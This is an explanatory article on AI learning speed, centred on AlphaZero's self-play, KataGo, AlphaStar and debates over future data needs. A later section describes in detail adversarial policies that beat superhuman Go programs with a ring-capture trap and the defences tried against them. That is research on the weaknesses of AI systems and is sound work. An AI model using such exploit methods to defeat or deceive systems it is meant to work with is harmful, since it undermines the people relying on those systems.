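# How fast AI systems learn skills: AlphaZero's self-play and the data future systems will need

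## What does it mean for an AI to learn a skill quickly?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn skills from data or practice, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Chess programs, chatbots and self-driving cars now all use it, but they need very different things in order to learn. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that overtook a champion chess engine after four hours of playing against itself, without learning from any human games. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from trillions of words that people wrote. People disagree about whether future models will need more human writing, far less, or a different kind of material, partly because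 "fast learning" can mean at least four things.

### How a neural network learns

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula arranged in layers of small units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the results and passes a number on. These connection strengths, and a few similar numbers, are the network's parameters. A large language model has billions or trillions of them.

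Suppose a network has to rate chess positions. Its input is a list of numbers that record which piece stands where, and its output is a single number, close to +1 if White should win and close to −1 if Black should win. The parameters start out random, so the first ratings are worthless. To improve them, a training program compares each rating with the right answer, works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves them all a little in that direction. It repeats this many millions of times, with one position after another. Nobody has to teach the network concepts such as a pinned bishop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how useful features emerge from the corrections alone: in a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper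 layers combine into faces or objects.

An AI system needs a source of right answers to learn from. When it learns from examples, the answers come with the data. Someone has collected positions along with strong players' judgments of them, or photographs along with the names of the animals in them, so the system can check its answer on every example.

In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, instead of being given such answers. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A reward carries far less information than a worked example. A game of chess may run to eighty moves and yield a single result, which doesn't show which move decided it, so the program must play a great many games before training can distinguish good moves from lucky ones.

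Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the program practices by playing against itself. AlphaZero began with random parameters and chose the moves for both sides. When a game ended, the rules of chess determined the score (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The training program then adjusted the parameters, and the adjusted network played the next games. The opponent therefore improved as fast as the learner. People supplied the rules and the learning method but no games.

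Language models learn in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an immense body of text. Tokens are chunks of text that average about four characters in English, somewhat less than a word. The model is learning from examples that include the answers, since the text already contains each next token. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, often from a verifiable reward, which a program can compute by checking the result, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

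### Four measures of speed

Elapsed time, the simplest measure, is how long it takes from the start of training until the system has the skill. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, regardless of how many machines share the work, and it largely determines the cost of chips and electricity. The amount of experience is how much the learner sees or tries, which can be counted in games, miles of driving or tokens of text. Human data is the part of that experience that people made, such as books, recorded games or expert demonstrations. A program that plays against itself accumulates experience without using human data. Synthetic data, which a model or program generates, also counts as experience but not as human data, though the model that generated it usually learned from human data first.

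Two rough equations tie the first three measures together:

training compute ≈ units of experience × operations spent on each unit

elapsed time ≈ training compute ÷ operations per second

The second one holds only while the machines never have to wait for new experience to come in. In a board game they don't.

Suppose two programs, Solo and Fleet, learn the same board game to the same standard. Solo runs on one machine and learns from 1,000 recorded games by human masters and 9,000 games of its own. It spends three minutes on each game, mostly reviewing the moves. Fleet runs on a thousand machines of the same make. It uses no human games and spends only one minute on each of its own, but it needs 300,000 of them.

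| Measure | Solo (one machine) | Fleet (1,000 machines) | Quicker learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 500 hours | 5 hours | Fleet, by a factor of 100 |
| Training compute | 500 machine-hours | 5,000 machine-hours | Solo, by a factor of 10 |
| Experience | 10,000 games | 300,000 games | Solo, by a factor of 30 |
| Human data | 1,000 games | none | Fleet |

Fleet mastered the game in an afternoon, but someone paying for the electricity might prefer Solo. On a single machine, Fleet would play the same 300,000 games and reach the same standard after 5,000 hours, or about seven months. The other 999 machines only reduced the elapsed time. AlphaZero's four hours also depended on parallel hardware, since 5,000 specialised chips produced its games simultaneously.

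The same split appears in practice. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares three standard reinforcement learning methods on 18 control tasks with simulated bodies, such as getting a two-legged figure to walk. PPO learns from fresh attempts, which it gathers from 2,048 copies of the simulator at once. The other two methods get more out of each attempt. SAC reuses stored experience, while TD-MPC2 learns to predict how the body will move and uses those predictions to plan ahead. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions with the simulator, but PPO often reached strong performance in less time. When the task was to spin an object with a simulated finger, PPO was clearly faster than the others but needed clearly more experience in the same training runs. Some of this difference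 comes from convention, because SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran with their usual single simulator, and parallel versions might close the gap.

The amount of experience a model gets and the amount of human data it needs can differ just as widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), points out that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a language model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, so one problem written by a person can give the model a thousand attempts' worth of experience.

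### What the learner already knew

Sample efficiency, which some authors call data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Solo is thirty times as sample-efficient as Fleet. The level has to be part of the claim because the ratio between two learners depends on it. One may pick up the basics sooner and then stall while the other keeps improving.

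A harder problem is that learners start with different amounts of knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at any one task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it in two other ways. The first is to build the knowledge in. Chollet's extreme example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose ability came from what engineers had put into it. Judged only by how many practice games it learned from, it would seem to have learned extremely quickly. The second way is to supply unlimited data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with a suitable action for each and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With endless practice data, it could "solve" any video game, but it would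 be no better at learning the next one. A fair test therefore has to control for both the learner's prior knowledge, or priors, and its amount of experience.

People bring a great deal of prior knowledge to almost everything. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, which disagrees with the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors". Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who took a simple platform game, in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids hazards, and redrew it to remove familiar cues. In some versions, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects, or background textures hid which surfaces would bear weight. In another, the whole game was turned on its side. When the main visual cues about objects were all masked at once, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. They explored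 almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. A reinforcement learning program tested on a smaller, related game was barely affected by the loss of most of these cues because it had never used them, though it did slow down when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The people were just as capable in every version, but they learned more slowly when they couldn't use what they already knew.

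The same ambiguity affects machines. A language model that sees one example of an unfamiliar notation in its prompt will often use it correctly afterwards. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model learns the task from the prompt with no change to its parameters. We can say the model needed one example, or one example plus the trillions of tokens of its pretraining. Either count is defensible if we say which we mean.

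Comparisons between people and machines can still be informative. Byrnes grants that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's entire training record, because the teenager also has years of life to draw on. But he adds that nobody today can take a general learning algorithm, train it on the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, give it thirty hours of driving practice, and get a competent driver. He therefore thinks a gap remains even when both the person and the machine have prior experience.

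### Why forecasters care

For anyone trying to predict how fast AI will change, the measure to watch is whichever one runs short first. Chess games arrive as fast as computers can play them, so AlphaZero's developers could turn more chips into less waiting. Driving experience arrives at the speed of traffic, and safety limits how boldly a car can experiment. In such fields the time needed is closer to

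elapsed time ≈ experience needed ÷ rate at which the world supplies it

and extra chips help only if they somehow reduce the experience needed or provide a good substitute for it. The news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, reports this as the sceptics' standing example: self-play took hours to master chess, while self-driving cars have taken decades.

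The amount of experience an AI needs to learn a new skill can change a forecast by years. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, addresses the worry that AI would need millions of recorded run-throughs of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It argues that AI systems able to do AI research would first find a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person, and that the remaining data could then be collected within a few months. The argument depends on the distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is hopeless at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games, with a separate network for each. Forethought expects a good learning algorithm to carry over in the same way from digital tasks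 to practical ones, even where the skills themselves do not.

In Patel's very different account of the present, each skill that a language model gains takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write model answers, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He cites job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. If that continues, abilities will spread through the economy one dataset at a time. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that better sample efficiency would not be enough even for AI research itself, since much of the necessary data does not exist, either because it is people's unspoken know-how or because it depends on studies that no one has run yet.

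According to Transformer, the two camps differ mainly over timing. One expects the world to start transforming within months once AI can improve itself, while the other thinks the necessary steps could take five years, twenty, or more.

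## How did AlphaZero learn from the rules alone, and how much practice did it take?

AlphaZero grew out of DeepMind's work on Go, a game in which two players compete to surround territory by taking turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. For years, Go programs had been stuck at about the level of a strong amateur. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one.

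### From human games to none

AlphaGo learned first from people and then from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its two neural networks. The policy network, which picked out promising moves, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, using games the policy network had played against itself.

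The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list other simplifications: a single network both chose moves and predicted the winner, its only input was the stones on the board, and the program no longer played out fast random games to judge a position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and after 36 hours overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks, while the older program ran on 48.

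The same paper also tested the value of human games by training a second network of the same design to predict expert moves from a database of those games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

The self-taught player also learned skills in an odd order. After three hours it captured stones greedily, much like human beginners, and by 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. But it didn't understand "ladders", long forced capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons, until much later in training.

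AlphaZero, introduced in December 2017, was a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Because Go is symmetric, AlphaGo Zero could rotate and reflect each position to get eight training examples from it. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward, so Silver and colleagues dropped it. They also accounted for draws. AlphaZero kept one network and updated it continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used a new network for self-play only after it beat the previous best in a test match.

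The algorithm then learned chess, Go and shogi with almost identical settings, but with a separate network for each game. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

### The network, the search and the loss

AlphaZero's network computes

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position. In chess the input is a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Most of them mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with the illegal ones set to zero. The output v is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move.

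AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and keeps a record of them in a branching tree. During training each search consisted of 800 simulations, and each simulation goes as follows:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest total of Q + U (explained below).
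2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it and run the network on it once. If the game is over there, use the actual result instead.
3. Carry the resulting value back up the path and update the averages along the way, switching the sign at every move, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after making the move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly explored:

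U = k × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this particular move, and k is a constant. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the search favors moves with a high P early on but keeps favoring them only if they lead to good results.

After 800 simulations, the program calculates the share that went to each move. These shares are the search probabilities, π. In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to π, so that the games vary, and repeats the procedure for the other side. When the game ends, its score (+1, 0 or −1) becomes z. Every position from the game becomes a training example containing the position, its π and z.

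Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss, a measure of total error:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the actual one. The second, a sum over all moves, compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's probabilities π, and is smallest when the two are equal. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

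### Why the search result is a better target

Suppose White has three sensible moves. The network assigns 60% to taking a pawn, 30% to retreating a bishop and 10% to advancing a pawn at the edge of the board. It rates the position at v = +0.40. These estimates don't account for Black's reply to the pawn capture, a check that wins a knight.

The first simulations mostly go to the pawn capture, and the values look good. As the search continues, some simulations reach Black's check and come back with bad values. The average for the capture falls, and later simulations go to the bishop move instead. With invented values, and with k = 1.5, the search might end like this:

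| Move | Network's probability (p) | Simulations | Average value (Q) | Bonus (U) | Search probability (π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 0.60 | 64 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Retreat the bishop | 0.30 | 704 | +0.30 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Advance the edge pawn | 0.10 | 32 | +0.19 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Q and U add up to 0.32 in every row. The simulations have spread out until every move has the same priority for the next one.

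The network gave the bishop retreat a probability of 30%, and the search set its training target at 88%. The second term of the loss is 1.19 (using natural logarithms) and would drop to 0.44 if the network matched the search exactly. If the game later ends in a draw, the first term is (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16, which nudges v downwards.

One small update won't teach the network about this check, but many similar examples will gradually raise p for moves that avoid such tactics. The next search then starts from a better first guess and uses its 800 simulations to examine deeper lines of play, which gives the network a better π to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes one way of choosing moves and returns a stronger one.

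Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Search helps partly because it averages many evaluations, so a neural network's occasional large errors about single positions tend to cancel in a large tree. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass the value of one final position up the tree, so one large error can decide the move.

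In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style chess program on a single machine. With the same network and opponent, increasing the search from 200 to 1,600 simulations a move raised the program's score from 32% to 75%.

The loop worked less well when Braun tried to save computation by training a controller to predict how much search each position needed. More than a third of positions received only about 36% of the usual search on average, and the resulting players trailed those trained the ordinary way by roughly 60 to 100 Elo points. He tentatively suggests that a short search mostly reproduces the network's own guess, which gives the network little to learn from.

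The rules of the game help keep the search from merely amplifying the network's mistakes. Without relying on the network, the search can use the rules to identify checkmate exactly in a simulated line, and the rules also determine the result of every finished game. Even a random network can therefore get reliable corrections near the end of a game, and as its evaluations there improve, they can correct its evaluations of earlier positions.

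### The knowledge that was built in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Silver and colleagues are specific about the exceptions:

- The program had a perfect copy of the rules. It used them to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.
- The inputs and outputs had the shape of the board, which suits a network designed for grids.
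- The encoding included details such as castling rights, repeated positions, the number of moves without progress and the ways each piece can move.
- The typical number of legal moves in each game set the scale of the random noise that the program added to p at the start of each search. The noise makes the search try moves that the network would otherwise ignore.
- Chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length counted as draws. Go games that ran too long received a score under the normal counting rules.

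AlphaZero had no piece values, no library of openings and no tables of solved endgames. Stockfish, the chess engine it overtook, could use all three, and it also had hand-designed measures of king safety, pawn structure and other features. Yet in self-play AlphaZero discovered and frequently played each of the twelve openings most common in a large online database of human games.

The rules are the most valuable item on the list. They gave the program a ready-made, perfectly accurate simulator in which it could try a move, get the exact resulting position and take the move back. DeepMind's later MuZero learned to play without having the rules for its search. A less obvious advantage was that AlphaZero reused search settings DeepMind had already tuned for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero's famous training hours don't include that earlier work on Go.

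### The matches and the dispute over them

DeepMind estimated AlphaZero's strength during training from games played at one second a move. By this estimate, it passed Stockfish after 4 hours, the shogi champion Elmo after less than 2 hours, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after 8 hours.

Training continued for 9 hours in chess, 12 in shogi and 34 in Go. The trained programs then played 100-game matches at one minute a move. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72. In shogi, it beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. In Go, it won 60 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

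The chess result drew objections within days. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected reactions from leading players and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad considered the match score "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish has elaborate methods for deciding when to spend extra time on a critical move, but the match gave it a fixed minute per move, which made them useless. The Stockfish version was a year old, ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected many more draws under more normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing AlphaZero's to a supercomputer and Stockfish's to his laptop.

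DeepMind replied a year later with a new match, reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship it won in 2016. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening library, as well as matches that started from championship opening positions. It still won more games than it lost when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

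Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. The results imply that AlphaZero led by about 100 Elo points in the first match and about 50 in the second. So the original conditions probably did exaggerate AlphaZero's advantage, but it was the stronger player in both matches.

The hardware AlphaZero and Stockfish used is hard to compare, and Romstad called their contest "apples to orangutans". AlphaZero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) compares the speed of one TPU to that of a high-end graphics card that anyone could buy. But Stockfish couldn't use chips of this kind, and AlphaZero would have been far too slow without them.

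His other complaint is more relevant to learning speed. He called the four hours "highly misleading" because of the hardware used for training. Besides the 5,000 TPUs that played the games, 64 of a newer type updated the network.

### Counting the games

The whole chess run produced 44 million games in 9 hours:

44,000,000 games ÷ 32,400 seconds ≈ 1,360 games per second

This works out to one game every 3.7 seconds on each of the 5,000 chips. AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds per move in training, so a game would have lasted about 92 moves, counting both sides. That is a realistic length for a chess game, which suggests that the published figures are consistent with each other.

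AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If games accumulated in step with training, it had played about 19 million by then. The same arithmetic works for the other two games:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Games per second | 1,360 | 560 | 170 |
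| Point at which it passed its rival | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Estimated games by then | 19 million | 4 million | 5 million |
| First-generation TPU-years for the run | 5.1 | 6.8 | 19 |

A TPU-year is one chip working for one year. The chess run used 5,000 chips for 9 hours to play games, which is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five TPU-years. About 20,000 of those chip-hours came in the first four hours. The 64 chips that did the training added only 576 chip-hours over the full run. Nearly all the computation therefore went into playing the games, and most of that went into the search. At 800 simulations a move, 44 million games come to more than three trillion simulations.

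The Go column comes from the 2017 preprint. In the later *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues report 13 days of training for Go, with AlphaZero passing the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol after 30 hours. On the same 5,000 chips, 13 days is about 178 TPU-years. The chess and shogi times are essentially the same in both papers.

A generous guess is that a professional chess player plays 100,000 games in a career, or about seven a day for forty years. By that measure, AlphaZero had played about 190 careers' worth of chess when it passed Stockfish, and 440 by the end of the run. Counting only serious tournament games, at perhaps 80 a year for forty years, it had played nearly 6,000 careers' worth by the four-hour mark. These ratios overstate the gap in one respect, because AlphaZero was by then much stronger than any person and would have needed fewer games to reach a professional's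 level. They also leave out what a professional learns from books, coaches and other people's games.

### What later programs saved

Romstad's 2017 prediction that creating such programs would stay far beyond the budgets of hobbyists and average companies held for barely more than a year. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo, a Go program that also starts from random play and uses no human games. It trained for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs), or 1.4 GPU-years. Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo, had used 2,000 GPUs of the same type for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu adds that several people had used his code to train programs to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

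Much of the gain came from extracting more information from each game. In AlphaZero's method, the v output learns from one win or loss per game, however long the game was. KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end. When it misjudged one corner, the training signal identified the error in that corner, which the game's result alone could not do.

KataGo also varied how long it searched from move to move. Good search probabilities need long searches, but predicting results well needs many finished games, and long searches increase the computation each game takes. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a quarter of its moves, trained only on those, and played the rest quickly to finish the game.

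To see how much each idea contributed, Wu repeated a two-day stretch of training with one component removed at a time. Without the predictions of ownership and score, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Without the mix of thorough and quick searches, it took 1.37 times as long. Six such factors multiply to about 9, with general techniques contributing a factor of roughly 3.6 and Go-specific ones a factor of roughly 2.6. Wu suspects that 9 is an underestimate, because several of the techniques mattered more as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

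The fiftyfold reduction in computation is relative to ELF, because Wu couldn't rerun AlphaZero itself. He estimates AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to three days on 5,000 chips, though the preprint gives 34 hours and the *Science* paper gives 13 days. The number of games fell much less than the computation. KataGo's main run took 4.2 million games, about a fifth of AlphaZero's 21 million but close to the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. KataGo still played more than forty times as many games as a generous estimate for a human career.

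KataGo's developers later used much more computing power to make it even stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how to attack such programs, puts the training of KataGo's newer networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times the original run.

In chess, Braun's 2026 program trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs and played 3.25 million games, less than a tenth of AlphaZero's total. It then scored 53% against Stockfish 13 using 100,000 simulations a move, but Stockfish was limited to 200,000 positions a move. The Stockfish that AlphaZero faced in 2018 searched that many positions in about a three-hundredth of a second. Braun's program hasn't been shown to be nearly as strong as AlphaZero, so comparing how much training each needed would exaggerate the progress.

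Braun also found that KataGo's mixture of thorough and quick searches wasn't worthwhile in chess, so some of KataGo's efficiency is evidently specific to Go. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are easier to predict, so finishing more of them helped less, while the quick moves still used 43% of the planned search.

### Fast by the clock, and free of human games

AlphaZero learned quickly in elapsed time only because it used thousands of chips. Playing the games it needed to pass Stockfish would have taken about 5,000 hours, or seven months, on the single four-chip machine it used for its matches. That is still short compared with the decades of human work behind Stockfish.

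AlphaZero also needed no human games, but it learned slowly when measured by compute or experience. Its training used a lot of compute for a single board game, and KataGo soon showed that much of this kind of compute was avoidable. The amount of practice was even larger by human standards, at 19 million games to overtake one opponent.

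## Why did self-play work in board games, and where else has it worked?

AlphaZero could replace human games with its own practice because board games meet four conditions. They have a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run, an unambiguous result, an opponent who is always at the right level, and full information for both players. Developers have since tried similar training in video games, mathematics and programming, where they had to make up for missing conditions, usually with human data.

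### What each condition contributes

The rules of chess gave AlphaZero an exact simulator that was fast enough to play more than a thousand games a second. A slow simulator limits how much a system can practice in a given time, and if the simulator is inaccurate, training rewards behavior that exploits the errors. For example, a robot trained in simulation might learn a walk that relies on an unrealistically grippy floor, then fall over in the real world.

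A finished game also has a result that nobody has to judge. If people rated the moves instead, the program would learn to earn high ratings. That would be much the same as playing well until the program found bad moves that people rated highly, or good moves that they rated poorly.

A copy of the program makes a well-matched opponent. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so they can't tell from the results which moves were better. Against a copy of itself, the program can win or lose at every stage of training.

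Finally, both players see the whole board, so every chess position has a definite value under best play, and a search can estimate it by looking ahead. In poker, some cards are hidden, and the value of a bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means. If a player bets only on strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold, so a good player has to bluff in the right proportion.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies when players choose without seeing each other's moves. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock. The next version beats it with paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but the program never gets better. No opponent can gain an advantage over a player who picks each option with equal probability. A program can approach that strategy by training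 against all its past versions instead of only the latest, a method called fictitious self-play.

AlphaZero's method relies on full information about the game, but other methods don't. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* cites some that have beaten professional poker players or can handle Stratego, a board game in which players can't identify each other's pieces.

### StarCraft and the human replays

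StarCraft II is a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. The game software is a perfect simulator and the winner is clear, but players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. Players also have far more choices than in chess. In its October 2019 version (Google DeepMind, 2019), DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a ten-minute game involved thousands of actions.

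AlphaStar therefore began by learning to imitate people. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it first trained on 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22% of human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it was penalized for straying too far from human play and sometimes received extra reward for following a building plan taken from a human game.

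The difficulty was exploration. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so training steers it away from aircraft even though skilled use of them might win. Random experiments would almost never produce the thousands of correct actions in a row needed to discover this. The human games gave AlphaStar working versions of many strategies, which it could then improve.

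To avoid going in circles, AlphaStar trained in a league of opponents. The main players spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and about half on past players in the league, with a preference for those they found hardest to beat. If x is the main player's chance of beating a given opponent, that opponent's share of the games is proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where p controls how strongly the hardest opponents dominate. With p = 2 and three opponents whom the main player beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The strongest of the three gets 71% of the games and the weakest about 1%.

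The league also contained "exploiters", whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes the league as a curriculum, because the changing opponents kept giving the main players something new to learn.

The twelve players in training each used 32 TPUs for 44 days, for a combined total of 46 TPU-years. On the game's official server, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of ranked human players with imitation alone, and league training raised that to 99.8%.

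Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of each ingredient in a smaller experiment limited to one map and ten billion steps. On an Elo scale where a player that never acts scores 0, the version that made full use of human data reached 1,540. The version with no human data reached 149, well below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. A longer run might have done better, but starting without human data, as AlphaZero did, clearly did not work within that budget.

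Plain self-play, starting from the human games, reached a rating of 1,519 in the same experiment, close to the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against past opponents. But the player trained by self-play alone forgot how to beat some of its past versions. Its win rate against the most difficult one averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding the exploiters to the mixture raised the main player's rating to 1,824.

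A smaller example suggests that success inside a league can be a poor guide to success outside it. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training programs to play a card game with hidden information and chance. In one method, the program kept playing a set of fixed opponents as well as snapshots of itself. This method did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models) but finished near the bottom in the playoff among the trained programs.

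### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go meets all four conditions, but self-play still left a serious gap in what the programs learned. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacker trained against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it specialized in beating that one opponent.

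The first attack got KataGo to pass too early when it played without search, and a simple rule about passing stopped this attack completely. The next attack worked even when KataGo searched deeply. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

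KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but began winning again after further training against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and also tried a more thorough defence, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

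| Version of KataGo | Defence against the ring attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | No search | 100% |
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Practice on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
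| Researchers' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Researchers' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 simulations a move, so every row with search shows a superhuman player losing often. The rows don't measure progress cleanly, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time. But attacking still took less computation than defending. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender.

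People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

To test whether the type of neural network was to blame, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer. It reached professional strength but fell for the same trap. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself sees only the positions its own style produces. If neither copy ever tries to build the trap, neither gets practice escaping it. Self-play provides an evenly matched opponent, but not necessarily a varied one. AlphaStar's exploiters addressed this weakness but required training many more players.

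The episode also shows that a self-taught system can be "superhuman" overall and still handle some positions badly. KataGo beats professionals in normal play, but it evaluates one kind of position worse than a beginner who has heard about the trick. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cited these exploits three years later to argue for checking such programs against exact proofs.

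### A proof checker as the referee

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean. Lean shows the user what remains to be proved. The user enters a command that performs one step of reasoning, and Lean either rejects the command or displays the new state of the proof. Lean therefore acts as a simulator and also checks the result, so no person has to judge it.

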